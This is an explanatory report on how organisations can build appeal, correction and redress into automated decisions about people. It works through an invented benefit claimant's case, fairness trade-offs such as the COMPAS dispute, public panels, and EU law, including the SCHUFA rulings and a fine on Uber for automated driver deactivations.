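# Designing Appeal, Correction and Redress for Automated Decisions

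## Automated decisions and the three ways they can be wrong

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software determines or affects the outcome. Public agencies use automated decisions to award and stop benefits, trace parents who owe child support and screen air passengers. Banks, employers and online platforms use them to refuse loans, sift job applications and suspend accounts. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software to decide about people, even if someone else wrote the code. An adverse decision refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something a person has or seeks. Many adverse decisions are correct. Appeal, correction and redress are ways to find the wrong ones, reverse them and make good the harm.

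Automated decisions can rely on predefined rules, without artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts rule-based systems as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes three routes to automation. An agency can translate a written policy into code, as many benefits offices have done. A deployer can train a model to imitate judgments that people used to make informally, as with essay-grading software. A deployer can also search past data for patterns that predict an outcome it cares about, such as whether borrowers repay, and act on the predictions.

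### How software reaches a decision

Each route follows much the same sequence. The deployer holds data about a person. A program applies a rule to the data or turns them into a score, compares the result with a threshold, and triggers an action such as a payment, refusal or suspension.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the scored version as a formula. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the data that the deployer holds about someone, $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})$ the model's estimate of the probability that this person will, say, repay a loan, and $\tau$ the threshold. The decision is

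$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where 1 means that the bank grants the loan. Errors can enter at each symbol. The data on file may differ from the truth about the person. The estimate comes from other people's histories and may be off. The threshold is a choice about which mistakes to tolerate: a bank that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 (invented figures) suffers fewer defaults and turns away more people who would have repaid.

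A person often signs off the result before it takes effect, but this helps less than one might expect. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a law article on American government systems, describes benefits software in Colorado, California and Texas that issued vast numbers of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised its output. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The EDPS similarly considers a decision to be in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. The definition above therefore includes software that only shapes the outcome.

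### One claimant, three kinds of wrong

Joan Pryce, the benefit she claims and the figures in her case are all invented. The benefit pays £500 a month to people who work at least sixteen hours a week and earn less than £1,200 in the month. Joan works twenty hours a week and earns £900. In April the program stops her payment, and a clerk approves the stop along with several hundred others. This could have gone wrong in three different ways.

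**A false fact.** The program matches payroll records to claimants by name, and it has added £700 earned by another Joan Pryce to Joan's record, so her income for April appears as £1,600. The rule is sound and the program applied it correctly, but to an income figure that included someone else's wages. The remedy is to correct the record and run the decision again. If the clerk restores April's payment but leaves the faulty match in place, the other woman's wages will be counted again in May.

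Citron reports that the US Federal Parent Locator Service, which compares databases to find parents who owe child support, has wrongly identified people as debtors because they shared a name with one. In one case it attributed a $206,000 debt to the wrong man, who needed a lawyer and more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

**A program can misapply a rule to accurate data.** Suppose instead that every figure on file is Joan's own, and that all the amounts and dates are correct. The benefit rules assign a wage to the month in which it falls due. Her March wage was due on Sunday 31 March but reached her bank on 1 April, and her April wage arrived on 30 April. The program sorts wages by date of arrival, so it counts £1,800 for April and nothing for March. Joan has no false entry to correct. She needs the decision reversed, which means recalculating with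 each wage in its proper month and paying her £500. The deployer also needs to fix the code, because it has stopped payments to other people whose wages were delayed by a weekend.

Errors of this sort can be numerous. According to Citron, programmers built more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another excluded pregnant women, in breach of federal law.

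**An unacceptable rule.** Now suppose that Joan has cut her work to ten hours a week to look after her father, who has dementia. The rule requires sixteen hours and makes no exception for carers. The program has applied the rule correctly, so a reviewer who may ask only whether it did so has to reject her appeal. Joan objects to the policy itself because it penalises people for caring for a relative. The remedy is to change the rule, which only a body with authority over the policy can do. Defenders of the rule may answer that the benefit exists to encourage paid work. This is a dispute about values, which checking Joan's file can't settle.

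Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish two senses of "arbitrary". A deployer may apply its criteria inconsistently, or it may apply them consistently without having a good reason for them, like a coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the deployer's norms and consider only decisions that fail the standards it already professes. They reason that most disputes never reach a court and that a deployer is easier to persuade by appealing to its own principles. This approach is sensible for Joan's first two problems, but it does not help the carer.

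A prediction can be wrong even when the data are accurate and the software applies the threshold that the school chose. The software may, for example, flag an honest student as a cheat. Freiesleben and colleagues would call this decision "normatively incorrect" because it misjudges the student, even if the data warranted it. For practical purposes, the error belongs with the false facts, because the system has treated an estimate as a fact about her and she needs evidence about herself that overrides it.

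People can also disagree about which kind of wrong has occurred. Joan's wrong month has a real counterpart in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Four single working mothers found that two monthly wages sometimes landed in one monthly assessment period. The case note *Fatally upsetting the computer* explains that weekends and bank holidays move paydays. According to the High Court's judgment (2019), claimants with children to look after could earn £192 in each period without losing benefit, and every pound above that reduced the award by 63p. For an invented monthly wage of £1,000, the deductions total 2 × 0.63 × (1,000 − 192) = £1,018.08 if one wage falls in each of two periods, and 0.63 × (2,000 − 192) = £1,139.04 if both fall in one. The claimant with both wages in one period is £120.96 worse off, which is 63% of the allowance she couldn't use in the period without pay,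 as long as her award is large enough to absorb the deduction.

The High Court treated this as a misapplied rule. It held that the regulation called for an adjustment when pay received in one period really related to another, as the Court of Appeal recounted in 2020. The government replied that millions of automated calculations needed clear, easily identified inputs. According to Hall, in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, the Court of Appeal found that officials had read the regulation correctly, but that their failure to provide another way of calculating these claimants' earnings was irrational. The women therefore needed a new rule, rather than the recalculation under the existing rule that would have followed from the High Court's reading. A new rule came into force on 16 November 2020, as the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, records in *Universal credit, earned income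 and monthly pay*.

Sometimes there is no decision to reverse. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form made applicants choose their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Citron reports that the form was the only way to apply and that eligibility workers could not overrule it, so these relatives could not apply even though nobody had refused them in writing.

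### Appeal, correction, redress and recourse

In the version of Joan's case with the other woman's wages, Joan writes to say that the £700 is not hers and asks for her April payment. This is an appeal, a request that someone look again at a particular decision and change it. The agency deletes the £700 and reverses the stop. Both steps are correction, which means changing a wrong record, decision, rule or model. By now it is June, and Joan has missed a rent payment and paid £35 in bank charges. Redress makes good the harm that the wrong decision caused, by restoration, payment or apology. Here it would include the missing £500, the £35 and probably a letter to her landlord.

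An error can be corrected without an appeal, as when an engineer finds and fixes the payday bug before anyone appeals. It can also be corrected without redress, as when an agency resumes Joan's payments from June without paying her for April and May.

Recourse is what a person could change about their situation to get a better decision next time. Computer scientists have studied it a good deal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes one toolkit that produces a "flipset", a list of changes that would flip the model's prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which assumes that the decision was right, from contesting, which starts from the suspicion that it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that recourse concerns a future decision and contesting a past one. Recourse also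 presumes cooperation, whereas a person who contests a decision faces an organisation that may prefer not to have its errors found.

A deployer that offers only recourse asks the claimant to adapt to its mistakes. When the decision uses the wrong wages for Joan, recourse advice would be to keep her monthly earnings below £1,200, which she already does. In the carer's case, the advice to work six more hours a week would be accurate, but following it would mean leaving her father alone.

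The vocabulary is unsettled, so the same term can mean different things in different documents. Lawyers often use "recourse" to mean righting a wrong, while Australia's 2019 discussion paper on AI ethics used "recourse mechanisms" to mean avenues of appeal.

### From due process to contestability

The modern discussion begins with Citron. American law had two sets of safeguards on government power. An agency deciding about one person owed that person notice and a hearing, the core of what lawyers call due process. An agency making a rule for everybody had to publish it and take comments. Citron argued that software decides individual cases and makes general rules at the same time, without either set of safeguards. Programmers change policy when they turn it into code, creating new rules that nobody has debated, and the people affected get notices with too little detail to contest the decision.

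Citron also pointed out that courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its value. Paying an expert to examine a system's logic looks extravagant in a dispute over one family's benefits, even though the flaw the expert finds may have damaged thousands of other cases. She proposed that courts count those other cases too. She also wanted audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step, hearing officers who must explain any reliance on the computer, public source code, and tests with hypothetical cases before launch and after every policy change. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extended the demand for procedural safeguards to scoring systems, including a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions based on a score.

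European data protection law prompted the next work on contestation by giving people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) pointed to weaknesses in that right. It was unclear which decisions it covered, people might lack the information to use it, and the human who intervened might have their own biases. He proposed contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life. In a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), he wrote that users and third parties must at least be able to seek human intervention effectively.

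Contestability is the degree to which people affected by a system can effectively challenge it and its decisions. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed ethics principles and found no agreement on whether contestability is an end in itself or a tool for fairness and accountability. Most submissions described contestability in terms of existing complaint procedures for human decisions.

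In 2022, Alfrink and colleagues combined the scattered design advice into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to Joan's invented case.

| Element | Meaning | Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Features of the system** | | |
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone | A second name check disagrees with the match, so a clerk looks before the stop |
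| Interactive control | People can correct or override an output, or add information | Joan marks the £700 as not hers |
| Explanations | How the system reached the decision, and why it counts as justified | The letter lists each wage, its date and the £1,200 limit |
| Human review and intervention requests | A channel to a person with power to change the outcome | An adviser asks on Joan's behalf, and a clerk restores the payment |
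| Tools for scrutiny | Documents that let outsiders examine the whole system | A charity reads how the program assigns wages to months |
| **Practices of the developer and deployer** | | |
| Ex-ante safeguards | Assessment of likely harm before building | The agency estimates how many carers the hours rule would cut off |
| Agonistic development | Affected people argue over design choices while these are still open | Carers oppose the sixteen-hour rule in draft |
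| Quality assurance during development | Testing before launch | Testers try a payday that falls on a Sunday |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Monitoring, with appeals as feedback | Staff count the stops that follow two wages in one month |
| Risk mitigation | Training for the people who work with the system or live under it | Clerks learn how name matching fails |
| Third-party oversight | Scrutiny by regulators, auditors and civil society | An outside auditor inspects the program |

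The carer's complaint advances mainly through the practices, because a review of her own file cannot change the policy. The framework has limited evidence behind it. It synthesises a small set of academic papers, many of them containing proposals that nobody had validated in use, and Alfrink and colleagues left testing the framework to later work.

Later writers disagree about how broad the concept should be. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, keep it broad and propose a score from 0 to 1, which a deployer calculates from a self-assessment of eight properties such as traceability and ease of contesting. Huang and Grote narrow it to the information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They call the defence of the system as a whole "justification", because proof that a model suits a population differs from the information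 one person needs to contest a decision. Their distinction is useful for deciding what to put in a letter, but the broad sense is better for designing a whole scheme, because people like the carer have a grievance that begins with one decision and extends to the rule behind it.

A deployer first needs a reference standard, meaning the law, published policy or judgment by which it calls a decision right or wrong. Statistical measures of fairness between groups are part of this task. The deployer then has to meet the legal minimum or face penalties such as the fine on Uber. People need notice, reasons and evidence before they can appeal, and a competent reviewer, inside or outside the organisation, to hear the appeal. Many people with good grounds never complain, so the deployer also has to learn who they are and look for their cases itself, for instance by having staff re-examine a random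 selection of decisions, called an audit sample. Once it finds a pattern of error, it faces reopening (reviewing past decisions on its own initiative) and paying compensation, as Australia did after its unlawful Robodebt scheme. Finally, it has to repair the system that produced the errors and measure whether the repair has worked.

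## Deciding what counts as a wrong decision

Suppose the Joan who cares for her father appeals, and two reviewers read her file. One asks whether she worked sixteen hours, finds that she didn't, and upholds the decision to stop her payment. The other asks whether a fair system would cut off a woman in her position, decides it wouldn't, and restores the payment. Both reviewers read the file correctly. They disagree because the agency never told them which question to answer.

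The agency has to choose its reference standard before the first case arrives. If it chooses afterwards, it can pick whichever standard supports the decision under review, and claimants won't know what they have to prove. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, will also be a poor measure of the software because it will vary with the reviewer's temperament.

Personal judgment is too inconsistent to be the only test of whether a decision was wrong. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney, repeating six of the pairs in every session. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, participants on average changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and they were less consistent on pairs in which each patient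 had several advantages. These were lay people without a rule to follow, and trained reviewers may be more consistent, but experience doesn't eliminate disagreement. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven, often because they couldn't tell what a user had intended. According to the paper, the disputed cases are intrinsically harder, and language models also do worse on them.

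### Four sources of a standard

| Source | Who sets it | What a reviewer can find with it | What a reviewer will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Rules and decisions that nobody had authority to make | Lawful decisions that are harsh or foolish |
| Published policy | The deployer | Departures from the deployer's own commitments | Faults in the policy, and situations it doesn't mention |
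| Expert judgment | People trained in the subject, often through a professional body | Measurements and predictions that don't hold up | Disputes about values |
| Public judgment | A panel drawn from the population or from the people affected | Rules that people find unacceptable, and the ordinary meaning of words like "offensive" | Technical errors, and harm to people whom the majority overlooks |

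Legal standards carry the most force, but some official rules give the affected person no right to invoke. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, for instance, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Someone who never received a notice can't win an appeal on that framework alone. An agency can fix this by making a breach of the duty a ground for appeal in its own scheme.

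A reviewer who has only the published policy can check some kinds of error but not others, as a case from Washington, DC shows. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes IMPACT, a scoring system that the city's public schools used to dismiss roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Much of each score was an estimate of how much the teacher had added to pupils' test results. Using the policy, a reviewer could check that the score was added up correctly and that the cut-off was applied. A statistician could also challenge the estimate. The American Statistical Association warns that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores, and that rankings built on such estimates are unstable. However, statistical expertise cannot settle how many good teachers the city may dismiss in order to remove one bad one.

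Deployers sometimes ask experts too narrow a question. Hiring software vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, which compare results between groups. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of no vendor that has allowed independent testing of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one product gave the same candidate a much higher score. A tool like that could produce similar results for every group and still provide no sound basis for rejecting anyone.

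Experts and the people affected can also see fairness differently. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people without AI expertise judged the fairness of a system's outcomes differently from how AI specialists usually do.

Most schemes will need all four sources and an order of precedence among them. A sensible order puts law above policy, lets experts make the final decision on whether a measurement works, and uses public judgment where the policy's wording is open to interpretation or where somebody challenges the policy itself.

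### Society-in-the-loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) makes the best-known proposal for bringing public judgment into automated systems. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for an operator who watches an automated system, corrects its mistakes and is responsible for the result. This works when everybody agrees on the goal, as with a pilot who supervises an autopilot. Rahwan argued that it fails for systems with broad effects, such as software that filters the news for millions of people, because the people affected want different things and one expert can't settle that disagreement for them.

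He summarised his alternative as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", meaning human oversight plus an agreement among those affected. Society has to decide which competing values a system should favour, including which notions of fairness, and who will receive the benefits and bear the burdens. Engineers then turn the agreement into goals for the software, auditors compare its behaviour with those goals, and the public revises the agreement as technology and opinion change.

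Rahwan named several obstacles. Lawyers and ethicists can't always express their expectations in a form that engineers can implement, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that lawyers can verify. Negative effects on outsiders, such as the risk that a driverless car poses to pedestrians, are hard to measure. The journalist Walter Lippmann had argued that the public knows too little to make policy and should only check those in power. Rahwan accepted much of this but replied that experts can't dictate what a society should value.

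Rahwan's proposal is a conceptual framework that he did not test as an institution, but it is useful for thinking about appeals. He compared society's role to giving public feedback on legislation rather than supervising frequent small decisions. On that view, the public helps write the standard, and a reviewer applies it to Joan's case.

### How far panels of the public agree

A deployer can apply this idea by showing a panel a sample of cases and comparing the panel's verdicts with the policy. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports such a trial on chatbot replies. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and less often on political, sexual and graphic content.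 OpenAI changed some rules, postponed other changes, and decided against some for reasons of principle or feasibility.

The 80% figure measures agreement with a machine's reading of the policy, and OpenAI concedes that the policy leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI chose the prompts and didn't show participants the final proposals. It also made the final decisions, so the exercise was closer to consultation than to Rahwan's contract.

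A deployer can't tell from verdicts alone what criteria to write down, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked the same participants to rate and write criteria for a good reply. After cleaning, each prompt had about fifteen criteria, some of which contradicted each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary and another called for Islamic context. *CoVal* includes both the full list and a short version with at most four compatible criteria. The short list is easier to apply, but the full list shows where criteria conflict and the deployer still has to choose. In a later test, scores from these criteria picked the reply an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and matched the crowd's combined ordering on about 75% of comparisons.

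Online shopping disputes come closer to real appeals. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles 6,000 disputes between buyers and sellers on a platform where 17 volunteer jurors vote separately on each case. The jurors were unanimous in 13.9% of cases and split nine to eight in 9.1%. The 14 volunteers whose past cases supplied the data had voted with the final verdict 80.3% of the time. That figure is probably inflated, because their own votes counted towards the verdict.

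A nine-to-eight verdict could easily have gone the other way. If nine in seventeen of all eligible jurors favour the seller, a new panel of seventeen would find for the seller only about 60% of the time. A scheme that uses panels should record the margin with the verdict and treat narrow splits as a sign that the written standard is unclear.

The right size for a panel depends on its job. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of randomly chosen members needed to mirror a population to a given accuracy need not grow with the population. The bound grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, seventeen random members give a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, and a thousand give about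 3. Seventeen people can settle a dispute over a vacuum cleaner, but they are too few to establish what the public thinks of a benefit rule. These margins also assume random selection, so they do not apply to panels of volunteers.

Discussion makes panels agree more, but agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. According to Reissman, in *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree*, Guilbeault and Centola had 620 people with moderation experience classify controversial images. Those who worked alone reached 38% agreement, while those in networks of fifty agreed almost completely. But the networked participants earned money when a partner could identify an image from their tag, so they had a reason to settle on a common code, even a poor one. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers disguised members' names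 so that the same jury could meet again without knowing it. Juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority opinion. A deployer should therefore collect private votes before any discussion and keep them alongside the votes cast afterwards.

Panels are expensive, so a deployer can reserve them for cases on which people are likely to disagree. *Venire* (2024) presents a model that predicts which cases those are. On a large set of comments, sending a third of cases to a panel gave nearly as consistent decisions as sending them all. On a smaller set, reaching that level took 60% of cases. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a cheaper substitute called jury learning. It predicts how individual annotators would judge a post, simulates 100 juries with a make-up the moderator chooses, and reports the spread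 of verdicts. The choice of make-up can decide the result, so a deployer should publish the make-up it uses.

### When measures of fairness exclude one another

A panel may endorse several principles that no system can satisfy together. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) broke broad values such as privacy and fairness into criteria that an assessor can check, and found that some of these criteria are incompatible. They concluded that the people affected have to negotiate these conflicts. For fairness between groups, the conflict follows from simple arithmetic.

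Imagine that Joan's agency uses software to flag claims as overpaid and stops payment on every claim it flags. Four quantities describe its performance in any group of claimants:

- $p$, the base rate, is the share of claims that really are overpaid.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that really are overpaid.
- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of overpaid claims that the software misses.
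- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it flags anyway.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the relation between them:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

It can be derived by counting errors among $N$ claims, of which $pN$ are overpaid. The software flags $pN(1-FNR)$ of the overpaid claims. There are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false flags for every correct one, so $pN(1-FNR)(1-PPV)/PPV$ correct claims lose payment. Dividing this by the total number of correct claims, $(1-p)N$, gives the false positive rate.

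In this example, which uses invented figures, two groups have 3,000 claims each. The software has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups, and only their base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Overpaid claims | 1,500 | 600 |
| Overpaid claims that the software flags | 1,050 | 420 |
| Correct claims | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Correct claims that the software flags | 700 | 280 |
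| False positive rate | about 47% | about 12% |

An honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to lose payment as an honest claimant in group B. The agency can correctly reply that a flag is equally accurate in both groups, since 60% of flagged claims in each group are overpaid.

Suppose the agency agrees to a false positive rate of 12% in both groups. For a flag to remain equally likely to be right in both groups, the formula requires the software to miss 82.5% of overpaid claims in group A, against 30% in group B. People in group B can then complain that the agency pursues their overpayments and lets group A's go. Alternatively, the agency could keep both miss rates at 30% and let group B's false positive rate rise to 47%. It would then flag 1,120 correct claims in group B, and only 27% of its flags in that group would be right.

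So the agency can't resolve all three complaints at once: that honest people in one group are falsely flagged more often, that a flag is weaker evidence against one group, and that the software misses more overpayments in one group. The only exceptions are when overpayments are equally common in each group or the software never flags a correct claim.

The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. As *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* recounts, the news organisation ProPublica showed that Black defendants who were not rearrested had received higher scores than comparable white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a given score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so COMPAS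 could not meet both standards of fairness at once. Replacing the software with judges would not help, because the same limit applies to any imperfect decision-maker.

The base rates may also be misleading. The COMPAS data recorded rearrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Similarly, if Joan's agency investigates group A more closely, it will find more overpayments there, and part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.2 will come from the extra scrutiny. A reviewer should check for this before accepting that the conflict is unavoidable.

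A programmer who sets a threshold chooses between fairness measures by default, usually without saying so. Narayanan regards every fairness measure as at best a warning that something may be wrong, and holds that the strength of any remedy is a political question. The body with authority over the policy should therefore choose the measure, in public and before launch, after hearing from the people whom each kind of error would harm. For a state benefit, that body is a legislature or a minister who answers to one. A private deployer should publish its choice and its reasons, and accept that the law may overrule them. The reviewer of an individual case should have no part in the choice, because an honest claimant whose payment stops has suffered a wrong decision under any of the measures.

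### When the majority is wrong

Public judgment can be prejudiced, and a standard built on it will turn the prejudice into a rule. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, people rate an algorithm as fairer when it predicts in their favour, even if they have heard that it is biased against a particular group. A panel of people who have never cared for a sick parent may find the sixteen-hour rule fair. Hitzig and colleagues warn that their short list of criteria often reflects the participants' dominant views.

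The usual reply is that rights limit what a majority may decide. Rahwan's scheme includes this limit, but the stakeholders themselves identify the fundamental rights that a system must respect. If the majority also dominates that discussion, the limit does not protect the minority. Rights protect a minority only when somebody outside the panel, such as a court, can enforce them against the panel.

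Rubel and colleagues offer a moral test under which an action is permissible only if it fits principles that "each person subject to it could reasonably endorse". Majority support isn't enough. A person who objects has to compare her burden with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others, so she doesn't have an automatic veto. On this test the fired teachers have a strong complaint, because the city made their jobs depend on a score that poverty among their pupils could lower. Joan's complaint is more arguable. She can say that an exception for carers would place little burden on others, and the agency can say that the benefit exists to encourage paid work. Reasonable people who apply the test may still disagree about which argument is stronger.

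Equal treatment between groups doesn't establish that a decision is right. Narayanan asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Some critics object to jailing anyone for a crime that a program predicts, and their objection would still apply if error rates were equal across groups.

The rights-based reply is therefore strong against unlawful discrimination but weaker against lawful but harsh rules. If no law gives carers a right to an exception, a scheme that considers only rights claims will turn Joan away. The scheme also needs a way for people to complain that the rule itself is bad.

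### Writing the grounds of appeal

A ground of appeal is a reason that obliges the deployer to look again. It should be short enough for a claimant to recognise her own problem in it, and it should name someone with the power to act. The invented agency might publish these:

| Ground, in the claimant's words | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a fact about me wrong, or you left one out." | Evidence about the claimant | Case reviewer |
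| "My facts are right, but you applied the rule wrongly." | Law and published policy | Case reviewer |
| "Your prediction is wrong about me." | Evidence about the claimant, with expert advice on the score | Case reviewer who can set the score aside |
| "The decision breaks the law or infringes my rights." | Law | Case reviewer, then a court or tribunal |
| "Your system makes more mistakes about people like me than you promised." | The fairness measure that the agency published | Auditor with access to the agency's records |
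| "The rule itself is wrong." | Rights, the rule's stated purpose, and public judgment | Body with authority over the policy |

The grounds cover the three kinds of wrong from Joan's case and add complaints about predictions, law and groups. A claimant should only have to describe what happened, and the agency can then assign the correct ground. For complaints about groups, the agency should also supply the figures, since no individual can calculate a false positive rate from her own letter.

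Reviewers need criteria before they can apply vague terms. If a policy allows exceptions for "exceptional hardship", the agency can ask a panel to decide a set of sample cases and explain each decision, then write down the criteria that recur. Where criteria conflict, the body responsible for the policy has to choose between them. The agency should then have several reviewers decide the same test cases separately, and rewrite any criterion they keep disagreeing on.

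A challenge to the rule itself needs its own procedure. If each reviewer could ignore a rule that seemed unjust, one carer would keep her benefit while another in the same position lost it. But if reviewers rejected these challenges, nobody with the authority to change the rule would see them. The reviewer should decide the rest of the appeal and refer the challenge to the policy body, which must answer in writing by a fixed date. The body can give a single answer to a hundred carers who raise the same challenge. In the meantime, the reviewer should be able to continue payments where stopping them would cause serious hardship.

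Gaikwad and colleagues suggest testing any governance document by asking who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct it. Joan's challenge could follow the same outline. The sixteen-hour rule affects claimants who look after relatives, and it costs them £500 a month. She sends her complaint to the appeals office, which refers it to the minister who made the rule. The minister may keep the rule, but has to explain why encouraging paid work justifies applying it to someone who can't leave her father alone.

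## What the law already requires

Joan's agency must offer at least the grounds of appeal that the law requires, and it may offer more. The legal minimum varies a good deal from place to place, and much of it depends on what staff did before the decision took effect. Some of these laws don't apply at all if a clerk properly examined the file first.

### The European ban on solely automated decisions

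Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Stopping a benefit and refusing a loan both have such effects. A deployer may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the deployer relies on an authorising law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data and other sensitive data.

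Other articles of the GDPR require the deployer to tell people that it uses software to make decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and correct inaccurate data about them. The deployer normally has one month to answer a request.

Article 22 describes a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which left some doubt about whether people had to invoke it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition that binds the deployer even if nobody objects.

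The dispute was about who had made the decision. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank decided. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank didn't know how the score worked. In the notation used earlier, the estimate $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})$ can count as the decision even though another company sets the threshold $\tau$.

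The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", so a deployer that buys scores should find out how often its staff depart from them. If they almost never do, both the deployer and its supplier should assume that Article 22 applies.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people may learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interests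 against the company's. National law can't automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

Article 22 leaves a large gap because it covers only solely automated decisions. If a competent official studies Joan's file, believes the wrong payroll record and stops her payment, the article gives her no right to contest the decision. She can still demand correction of the record under the GDPR, but she has to rely on ordinary benefits law to get the decision reversed.

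### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty discussed here began with 171 French Uber drivers who complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue then complained to the French regulator on their behalf. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber.

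The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. It permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped both violations.

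Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was roughly 46% of the maximum under the GDPR. The cap is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber would have been about €1.78 billion. The regulator didn't publish the number of drivers affected or divide the fine between the two breaches. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, explained the fine by saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

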